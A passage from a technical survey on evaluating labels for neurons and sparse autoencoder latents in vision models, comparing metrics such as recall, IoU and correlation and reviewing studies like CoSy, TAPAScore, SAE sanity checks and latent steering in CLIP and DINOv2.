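| Label | Top 20 images that fit | Active images that fit | All images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 20 | 380 | 500 | 95% | 76% | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| animal | 20 | 400 | 4,000 | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
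| poodle | 2 | 20 | 20 | 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Recall is the share of the neuron's active images that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. (Some papers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, not the label as a prediction of the neuron.) Ratings of top-activating images measure only recall, which is biased toward broad labels, so "animal" scores higher than "dog". Precision is biased toward narrow labels, so "poodle" scores higher than "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) and correlation both put "dog" far ahead because they penalize labels that are too broad or too narrow.

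### Which metrics can detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that almost every earlier test of labels is a version of the same calculation. It starts with two lists that have one entry per image. The first, $a_k$, contains the activations of neuron *k*. The second, $c_t$, records how well label *t* applies to each image. The score is

$$s = s_M(a_k, c_t)$$

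where *M* is the metric, such as recall or correlation. Tests also differ in where $c_t$ comes from, which images they use, and whether they compare whole images or single pixels. The framework covers 18 metrics from 19 studies, including most of the tests described so far:

| Test | What decides whether the label applies | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd ratings of top-activating images | People | Close to recall |
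| Network Dissection | Labelled pixels | IoU |
| CoSy | The prompt behind each generated picture | AUC and mean activation difference |
| MAIA's evaluation | The prompt behind each generated picture | Close to mean activation difference |
| Linear Explanations | SigLIP | Correlation |

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics can be trusted by damaging a neuron's correct label in two ways. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the images the label applies to, which makes it too narrow, like "poodle" for a neuron that detects dogs. The extra labels test adds random images until the label applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad, like "animal". A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests. To pass, a metric had to score the damaged label more than 0.001 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. It had to do so both on real units from vision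 and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows some of the results for real units.

| Metric | Score fell for too-narrow labels | Score fell for too-broad labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
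| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

F1-score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. F1 combines precision and recall and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Plain accuracy failed both tests because it mostly depends on images that neither fit the label nor activate the neuron. In the dog example, a label that applied to no images would be correct for about 9,600 of the 10,000 images.

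Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to a concept that appears in one of every 1,000 images. If the label is broadened to cover twice as many images, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but the AUC for predicting the neuron from the label falls only from 1 to 0.9995. This insensitivity is a serious weakness when labeling sparse autoencoder latents, because training encourages these latents to activate rarely.

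Poor sampling can also make a good metric unreliable. To save money, language model researchers often calculate correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. When the mixture was half of each, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test, because the sample contained too many strong activations.

A label is too narrow if it names only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. The tests simulate errors by adding random images. Real labels don't go wrong this way, but the tests still seem to capture realistic mistakes, because the results were almost the same when Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader categories instead.

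A metric can pass both tests and still have flaws. Cosine similarity passes, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations changes its score a lot. Another test used units whose correct label was known and measured how consistently each metric scored right labels above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, while recall scored 0.67. However, most of these units were in final layers, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

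### Asking people about more than the top images

Correlation is expensive to measure with human raters because it depends on every image. Paying three people to judge one label on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *Beyond Top Activations*) presents a much cheaper way to estimate the correlation.

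A small random sample works badly. Each ImageNet class covers 50 of the validation images, so a random sample of 90 would miss a given class entirely 91% of the time. The study instead favours the images that probably affect the correlation most. The chance of choosing image *x* is

$$q(x) \propto \bigl|\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x) + 0.001\bigr|$$

where $\bar a$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c$ is SigLIP's estimate of whether the label applies, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image with 20 times the usual chance of selection then counts for one twentieth as much, which corrects for the uneven sampling. This reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

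Mistakes by raters are the other difficulty. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", crowd workers were wrong 13% of the time. For a concept in 50 of 50,000 images, this error rate would give about 6,500 false matches and only 44 true ones. The study therefore combines the ratings with a prior probability $\pi$ that the label applies. If *y* of *m* raters say yes and each is wrong with probability $\eta$, Bayes' rule gives

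$$P(\text{label applies}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^y\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^y\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^y(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

If two raters both say that a label applies, the probability that it does is only 0.31 with a prior of 0.01, but 0.98 if SigLIP's estimate gives a prior of 0.5. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors made the ratings about five times more efficient.

Together, the two techniques reduced the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720 for the same accuracy. The $720 paid for ratings of 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image. In the trial, estimates from this many ratings were typically off by 12% with SigLIP's priors and 16% with a fixed prior.

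The full study compared five methods on 100 neurons from the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-50 and 100 feedforward neurons from a ViT-B/16. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here each method could use only one concept. The table shows the average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
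|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| DnD | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that Linear Explanations is clearly the best. They think it did best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. They suspect that MAIA and DnD did worse because they concentrate on strong activations, which leads to overly specific labels, and because the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron.

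The ranking is probably right, but the size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. The method uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so SigLIP's priors may favour it. With the fixed prior, it leads the runner-up by only 0.02 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the ViT, and each average has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02. The study also scored labels on the same validation images that several methods had used to produce them, although *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends separate images. Some of the researchers also helped develop Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and DnD, so an independent repeat would be useful.

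DnD's results depend heavily on the test. Crowd workers who saw only top-activating images had strongly preferred its labels to CLIP-Dissect's. In this test, DnD did about as well as CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 and much worse on the ViT.

### Generating pictures of the label

*CoSy* needs no human raters. It usually generates 50 pictures for each label, then reports the AUC used to test LINE and the mean activation difference. The second measure is how far the neuron's average activation on the generated pictures is from its average on ordinary photographs, in standard deviations of its activations on the photographs.

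The benchmark can at least tell true labels from random ones. For neurons in the last layers of four classifiers, the true class names had AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Its developers, Kopf and colleagues, then used it to compare methods on 50 hidden neurons from each of six networks:

| Network | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
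| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

INVERT scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect by AUC on most networks, but this is weak evidence that its labels are better, because INVERT chooses them by AUC. CLIP-Dissect scored higher by mean activation difference on all four convolutional networks. MILAN's labels were often close to random by both measures. In a separate test on ResNet-18, FALCON's labels did about as badly, and all the methods generally scored lower in earlier layers.

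Some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard for any image generator to draw. But that can't be the only reason for its low scores. The crowdsourced study first compared eight methods automatically, using real images and SigLIP, and MILAN came last there too, with average correlations of 0.09 on ResNet-50 and 0.02 on the ViT.

The ranking also depends on the word lists the methods receive. Kopf and colleagues added the names of each dataset's classes to CLIP-Dissect's list. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested CLIP-Dissect without those names, and its AUC on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.87 instead of 0.95, though they used a different sample of neurons.

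The generator and the prompt also matter. Kopf and colleagues tried two generators and five prompts, and found that close-up prompts worked best for objects while more general ones suited scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the generator's effect more directly by switching LINE to a different generator from CoSy's. LINE's AUC fell slightly, but its average correlation with activations on real images hardly changed (0.047 and 0.046), which suggests that its labels were about as good with either generator.

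A more basic problem is that CoSy can't reliably detect labels that are too narrow. The neuron in the first table would respond to generated images of poodles at least as reliably as to generated images of dogs, so "poodle" could score as well as "dog". CoSy counts every ordinary photograph as a non-match, even if it shows the concept, so it needs a metric that doesn't heavily penalize these missed matches. Such a metric also doesn't heavily penalize a label that misses most of what the neuron responds to.

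Ratings of top-activating images have the opposite weakness, so the two tests could work well together. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests using people to measure recall and generated pictures to measure precision, then combining the two into an F1-score. "Animal" and "poodle" would both score badly on this measure. It would also cost much less than asking people about the whole dataset.

### Have better metrics led to better labels?

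A supporter of automatic labelling can accept that early tests were poor and argue that methods improve once researchers have a sound metric to aim for. The automated comparison in the crowdsourced study gives this argument some support:

| Method | Year | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 2017 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| MILAN | 2022 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 2022 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
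| DnD | 2024 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| MAIA | 2024 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 2024 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Linear Explanations is designed to predict activations across the dataset, and it has the highest correlation on both networks. When it could use more than one concept per neuron, its correlation on the ViT rose to 0.35, and it used fewer than two on average. MAIA and DnD, which use much more powerful language models, did worse than the older and far cheaper CLIP-Dissect. Progress seems to have come from fitting labels to the whole range of activations, and better language models haven't been a substitute for that.

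The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, because its word list suits scenes and simple patterns better than the animal species that late neurons in ImageNet models often respond to. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest that MAIA and DnD might do better on sparse autoencoder latents than on neurons, if top-activating images describe latents more fully.

LINE's 2026 results are mixed. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither of CoSy's metrics passes both sanity checks, so they also measured correlation. LINE had the highest average, 0.047, compared with 0.041 for DnD and 0.024 for both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. This is some evidence that LINE's success isn't only a product of CoSy. However, DnD beat LINE on both networks trained to recognise places, and the comparison left out Linear Explanations. Across neurons, LINE's CoSy scores were only weakly related to its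 correlations. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that selecting labels by a metric that passes both checks might work better.

Progress is hard to measure across these papers because their correlations differ so much. For CLIP-Dissect on the same layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, Oikarinen and colleagues report 0.19 and Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.03, although both used SigLIP to predict activations. Their results also differ on whether CLIP-Dissect or DnD is better on this layer. The two groups used different language models for DnD, and they may also have used different word lists or processed SigLIP's output differently. The 2025 study gives some support to the argument that sound metrics lead to better methods, but because of these differences, LINE's results can't confirm that the trend has continued.

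### Weak activations

Even the best of these labels leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. Linear Explanations averaged a correlation of 0.19 across the four columns of the human study, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in activation. Rating errors and the limit of one concept per neuron explain some of the shortfall, but much of it probably comes from weaker activations that the label doesn't predict.

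A high correlation can also hide this problem, because a few very strong activations affect it more than many weak ones. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 photographs of dogs, 1 on 4,950 outdoor scenes without dogs, and 0 on 4,950 indoor scenes without dogs. The label "dog" has a correlation of 0.88 with these activations. If only the top 1% count as active, the label's IoU is 1. Yet the outdoor scenes produce 83% of the neuron's total activation, and someone reading the label would not expect the neuron to respond to them at all. CLIP's East Africa neuron has a similar pattern.

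Clustered Compositional Explanations, a 2023 method, is meant to solve this by dividing a neuron's activation range into five bands and labelling each one separately. In the automated comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, its correlation was only 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.06 on the ViT, even with 15 concepts per neuron. But it uses the same limited word list as Network Dissection, and Oikarinen and colleagues had to adapt it to the ViT in a way its developers hadn't intended. Labelling weak activations separately might work better with a larger vocabulary.

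## Are dictionary features more interpretable than what they replace?

A label can predict a neuron's activation badly because the labelling method is poor or because no short label fits the neuron. People who favour dictionaries expect short labels to fit latents better. Comparing latents with neurons shows whether a dictionary improves on the units the model already had, and comparing them with latents from untrained SAEs shows whether a good score reflects anything the SAE learned. Researchers can also compare latents with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of a concept, to see how much of that concept can be recovered from the model's activations.

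### Matching latents to human annotations

Klotz and colleagues used images that people had already labeled with concepts. CUB contains bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO contains everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs on the CLS tokens that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for these images, and treated each latent as on or off for each image. For each concept, they then used the F1-score to look for latents that are on when the concept is present and off when it is absent.

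A single latent may not cover a whole concept because of feature splitting and absorption. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show dogs. Latent A is on for 60 of the dogs and nothing else, which gives an F1-score of 0.75. Latent B is on for another 35 dogs and five cats, which gives 0.50. Predicting a dog when either latent is on gives 0.95. The method therefore picks the best latent, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for another latent that fits the rest. Groups of up to three latents matched the annotations better than single latents in every SAE design.

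A group of latents counts as active if any one of them is active. This rule can combine "beagle" and "other dogs" into "dog", but it can't combine "stripes" and "belly" into "striped belly", which requires both at once. Klotz and colleagues use "striped belly" to motivate their method, so the method probably misses some of the split features it was designed to find.

A latent can also match an attribute only because the two tend to appear together. The four images that most activated the latent matched to "sports ball" in COCO were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball.

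### Changing one thing in an image

To catch such mistakes, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one concept. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, without changing its pose or background. In COCO scenes, the model removed one kind of object. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. The bird pairs still contain some errors. In a blind review, people rejected about 11% of 150 pairs that the classifier had accepted.

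The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents respond to the edit:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in the fraction of images where the added attribute's latents are on, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose edits change 100 birds from solid to spotted breasts. If the "spotted" latents are on for 10 of the original images and 60 of the edited ones, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If the "solid" latents go from 70 to 40, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3 and the score is 0.8. For scenes, where the edits only remove objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero.

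The matched latents aren't perfectly selective. When an edit should have left an attribute alone, the latent matched to that attribute still switched on or off in an average of 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes.

### Trained and untrained SAEs

An interpretability score should be much lower for an SAE with random weights than for a trained one. TAPAScore fell to almost zero on both datasets for an untrained TopK SAE, and the match with human annotations was also clearly worse. But the average monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, hardly changed. A score for how well the code keeps similar images close together was higher without training.

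This weakens the earlier evidence from CLIP, where latents had higher monosemanticity scores than the original coordinates. An untrained TopK SAE also produces a sparse code, so much of that improvement may come from sparsity alone. In its defense, the score was meant for single latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that its developers didn't design it to judge a whole SAE. People usually agreed with the score when they compared two units, so it may still be useful for choosing between latents.

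In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a harder baseline, mostly on language models. They trained SAEs while holding one part at or near its random starting values. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions and trained only the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's weights and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or above.

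The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The probing test picks the one latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes one fact inside the model, for example moving Paris to Japan, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
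|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels written by a language model were also about as good for the near-random version as for the fully trained SAE. Given only a latent's description, a language model correctly judged whether a text would activate the latent 88% of the time for the near-random version and 90% for the fully trained one. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, which helps explain the probing results.

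Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that full training helped in many cases. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The baselines are also only partly random, because each one trains at least half of the SAE. Even if a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start, training can point the remaining component, of size $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$, anywhere. The direction could therefore have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have almost no chance of closely matching a given feature, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not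 a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Their evidence on vision is much thinner. They looked at images that activate latents in Joseph's SAEs for CLIP and in random SAEs of the same shape, but scored neither. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The TAPAScore results are better evidence on vision and favour trained SAEs. But Klotz and colleagues tested only completely untrained SAEs, so partly random ones might do better on the edited images too.

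Korznikov and colleagues also showed that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features drawn from a known set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of each other, but SAEs trained on real activations seem to have the same trouble with rare concepts. For example, few birds in CUB have purple underparts, and Klotz and colleagues found none in the four images that most activated the latents matched to that attribute.

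### Dictionary size and supervised probes

A larger dictionary is more likely to match an attribute by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size to get the TAPAScore. With CLIP on the bird photographs, TopK dictionaries matched the attributes better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply.

Among the other designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries matched birds best at 512 and 256 latents, and their TAPAScores followed a similar pattern. JumpReLU's TAPAScores stayed fairly stable. On COCO, matching improved with size before levelling off, while TAPAScores eventually fell for every design except Matryoshka. The declines were milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka's TAPAScore for birds was highest at the largest sizes.

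The advice to use moderate dictionary sizes may not apply to the dictionaries that most teams train. Klotz and colleagues' largest dictionary had 4,096 latents, compared with 24,576 or more in several other studies of CLIP. They also trained on only about 6,000 photographs from CUB, with one vector per photograph. Reconstruction of new bird images got worse as the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries grew, which they interpret as overfitting. A dictionary trained on millions of patch tokens might not have this problem.

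Klotz and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each attribute on the same vectors that the SAEs received. On the bird attributes with CLIP, the probes matched the annotations much better than any SAE design did. CLIP's vectors contained the information, but the SAEs didn't put it into single latents or small groups of them.

The probes had the advantage of learning from human annotations, but this limits them to concepts that someone has thought to label, whereas an SAE might reveal a feature nobody was looking for. Some of the SAEs' shortfall also comes from the annotations. For the attribute "orange upperparts", the matched latents responded to orange birds in general, which counts as an error even though "orange" is an interpretable feature. Still, a probe seems to be the better tool for anyone who already knows which attribute they want and has labelled images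 of it.

### The autointerpretability score

Human annotations exist for only a small part of what CLIP or DINO might represent. An alternative is to test whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict its activation on new images. Researchers already did this for language models, where a latent activates on particular words. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the method to images:

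1. Train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA write a caption for each of the 16 squares.
3. Choose a latent and take five of the images that activate it most. Show a language model their captions, with the latent's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the latent responds to.
4. Give a language model this description and the captions for ten other images, five that strongly activate the latent and five chosen at random. Ask it to predict the activation in each square.
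5. Calculate the correlation between the 160 predictions and the true activations. This is the latent's autointerpretability score.

Google's Gemma model described one latent in a DINOv2 SAE as "green vegetation", with some detail about leaves and grass, and its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.76. The description was incomplete, because one of the squares it was based on showed a cloudy sky and had an activation of 6, as high as for a leaf.

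Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three vision transformers and three datasets. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, of which they scored the 200 with the highest average activation, excluding latents that were rarely active. The table averages their results over the nine SAEs of each design.

| Design | Latents active per patch | Autointerpretability score | Monosemanticity score |
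|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

Matching pursuit ranks first on one score and last on the other. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared these scores with measures of sparsity, reconstruction and dictionary structure, and found few strong correlations. They conclude that no single metric computed without human annotations can show whether a vision SAE is interpretable.

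Part of the disagreement comes from calculating the monosemanticity score with the published equation, which penalises latents that activate rarely. Suppose a latent is fully active on 100 of the 5,794 bird photographs, and these have an average similarity of 0.9. It scores about 0.0003, although a weighted average would give 0.9. The equation doesn't penalise a latent that is active on every photograph. The low scores for matching pursuit are therefore not evidence that its latents are hard to interpret.

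These results are also weak evidence about sparse dictionaries in general, because most of the SAEs weren't sparse. The ReLU version used about 6,100 latents per patch and the TopK version about 2,460, to reconstruct vectors of only 384 or 768 numbers. Matching pursuit used 100, and its latents were the easiest to describe, which is consistent with the view that sparsity makes features more interpretable.

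The ReLU dictionaries may have learned hardly any directions. The highest similarity between two directions was the same, 0.2111, in all six dictionaries trained on the supervised ViT and SigLIP, even though the activations came from two models and three datasets. The most likely explanation is that most directions stayed close to the same random initialization. If so, their average autointerpretability score of 0.26 is further evidence that near-random directions can have latents that are fairly easy to describe.

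Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the score with human judgments. They showed participants two latents from a matching pursuit SAE, one for branches and one for water, and asked them to describe each one and predict its activation on ten new images. Excluding vague answers left 16 participants. They also excluded 6 of the 20 images because the latent was inactive everywhere in them. Across the remaining 14, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The true agreement could therefore be weak or very strong, and because both latents had obvious meanings, the test can't establish whether the score works for difficult ones.

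A low score can result from the captions rather than the latent, because captions leave out much of what is in an image. LLaVA might describe a bird's wing without mentioning the curve or texture that activates the latent. Still, the captions do contain some of the relevant information, since shuffling them at random reduced the average score to about zero.

### Latents compared with the model's own units

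In another test, Chiaburu and colleagues compared latents with the coordinates of the vectors the SAE rewrites. For DINO's final layer on the bird photographs, latents averaged 0.35 on the autointerpretability score and coordinates averaged 0.28. Coordinates scored slightly higher on monosemanticity, 0.060 to 0.050. Results for earlier layers are harder to use because, in each layer, the researchers had to leave out between 127 and 181 coordinates whose true and predicted activations were both zero everywhere.

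This is a weak test of whether dictionaries improve on neurons. The latents came from one of the ReLU SAEs with half its latents active, so a sparser dictionary might have done better. The coordinates are also an easy baseline, as they were in the studies by Pach and Rao. The strongest case for reading individual units in a transformer concerns its feedforward neurons, which none of these studies includes. TAPAScore would suit a comparison between those neurons and a dictionary's latents, since researchers could match both to the same annotations and test them on the same edited images.

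### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If latents are the features a model uses, retraining the SAE should find the same ones. *Archetypal SAE* tests this by training SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. It pairs the directions in two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their total similarity, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Identical dictionaries score 1, while two random dictionaries of 2,000 directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.1.

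TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored 0.54. *Archetypal SAE* suggests, as a rough interpretation, that half the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are replaced. The average could also mean that most directions changed somewhat. Either way, a latent from one run may have no good counterpart in the next. For example, the second most important latent for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another run.

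An archetypal SAE makes training more stable by keeping the directions close to real activations. The method first groups the activations into 32,000 clusters and takes the average of each one, called a centroid. Every direction in the dictionary *D* must then be close to a weighted average of centroids:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of *C* is a centroid. The weights in each row of *W* can't be negative and must add up to 1. The last term, $\Lambda$, lets a direction move slightly away from the weighted average of centroids, up to a limit the researcher sets. If one centroid is (4, 0) and another is (0, 2), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the direction (3, 0.5), before any adjustment. An ordinary SAE could place the direction anywhere, including where no activation falls.

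The table compares the two designs on DINOv2, with 2,000 directions each.

| Measure | TopK | Archetypal, with small adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Stability between runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Average distance from the nearest real activation | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Highest similarity between two directions | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Stability improves greatly, while reconstruction barely worsens. The last row shows that at least two archetypal directions are nearly duplicates. This may be a disadvantage, because the case for dictionaries depends on directions being close to perpendicular.

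Some of the stability may come from the starting point. In the published code outline, each direction starts exactly at a centroid, so two runs that share their centroids start with the same dictionary. A stable dictionary can still be wrong, because a constraint can lead every run to the same mistake.

Other tests suggest that the constraint also helps find better features. In a supervised ViT, the average similarity between each class's weights in the final classifier and the closest dictionary direction rose from 0.29 to 0.50. This measure may favour archetypal SAEs, since a classifier's weights for a class often point towards the average activation of its images, and centroids are averages too. In images made by combining four objects, archetypal latents detected which objects were present with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81–83% for TopK. This test was easier than real use because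 each dictionary had exactly as many directions as there were objects.

### Concepts that are curves or surfaces

Two different dictionaries can also both be right if a concept's activations lie on a curve or surface (a manifold) rather than along a single direction. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should analyse these manifolds instead of individual directions.

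Suppose a model represents the angle of an edge as a point on a circle. An SAE can reconstruct every point with four latents whose directions are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, using at most two at a time. Another run might produce latents at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. The stability score between these dictionaries is only 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, even though both reconstruct the circle equally well.

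This partly answers the criticism that SAEs are unstable, because some differences between runs may be different ways of dividing up the same concept. Feature splitting also looks less like a training failure, since a curve has to be split somewhere if every latent is a direction. But it weakens the case for labelling latents one at a time. Even if each of the four latents got a reasonable label, such as "edges at about 45 degrees", a reader would still need to look at them together to see that the model represents angle as a circle.

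## Do the labels say what a feature does inside the model?

A label for a neuron or latent usually describes the images that activate it. It doesn't describe what later layers do with that activation. Sometimes they do almost nothing with it, as with the neurons that Describe-and-Dissect labelled "fishing". To find out what a neuron or latent does, researchers have to change its activation and observe the result, as the MILAN study did by deleting neurons that respond to text.

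A sparse autoencoder gives them a way to change one latent while leaving the rest of the vector alone. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation vector *x*, change latent *k* from $z_k$ to $z'_k$, decode the result, and add back whatever part of *x* the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If $d_k$ is the latent's direction, these steps amount to

$$x' = x + (z'_k - z_k)\,d_k$$

Suppose *x* is (3, 2) and the latent has an activation of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Setting the latent to zero subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from *x*, which gives (1.8, 0.4). The SAE's reconstruction error cancels out, so any change in the model's output comes from moving along that one direction. But the same subtraction works for any direction, including one found without an SAE, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the SAE was necessary.

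### Suppressing a latent for blue feathers

Stevens and colleagues want interpretability to work like experimental science, in which researchers observe, form a hypothesis and intervene to test it. In their main example, a classifier built on CLIP identifies a bird in a photograph as a blue jay. The researcher selects the patches that show the bird's wing. A program adds up each latent's activation over those patches, picks the most active latents, and shows other images that activate them. These images suggest that one latent responds to blue feathers.

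If the classifier relies on that latent, suppressing it should change the prediction to a similar bird that isn't blue. Suppressing it changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, which fits the hypothesis well. The test could have failed, since the prediction might have stayed the same or changed to another blue bird.

However, this is one chosen photograph. Suppressing another latent active on the wing might also have changed the prediction to a similar species, so the example needs a control. A direction calculated from labelled photographs of blue and non-blue birds might have worked just as well.

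In a second example, they trained a linear layer to label each patch of a scene from DINOv2's activations, then set a latent for sand to zero on every patch. The layer now labeled the sandy patches "earth, ground" or "water", while its predictions elsewhere hardly changed. Some of that selectivity is automatic, because zeroing the latent has no direct effect on patches where it was already zero, although attention can still carry changes over from other patches.

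### Brazil and car crashes

Stevens and colleagues also used latents to compare what CLIP and DINOv2 have learned. One CLIP latent responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 latent for Brazil was active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The closest DINOv2 latent for accidents missed some of the examples. They conclude that captions taught CLIP to group images that look different but share a meaning.

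That explanation is plausible, because captions often name countries and events. But failing to find a Brazil latent in one dictionary doesn't show that DINOv2 lacks the information. The information could be spread across several latents, or another training run could produce a latent for it. Training the same kind of simple classifier to detect Brazilian scenes from each model's activations would test the difference more directly. The comparison of latents also depends on when they are active, so it doesn't show how either model uses them.

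### How many latents can steer CLIP

Joseph and colleagues measured the effects of thousands of latents instead of choosing a few. They fixed one latent's activation at 150 on every token and used CLIP's text encoder to turn the resulting image vector into probabilities for 5,000 words. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word *v* for image *i* before steering and $\tilde P_i(v)$ is the probability afterwards, the latent's steerability is

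$$S = \sum_v \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\bigl(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\bigr)^2$$

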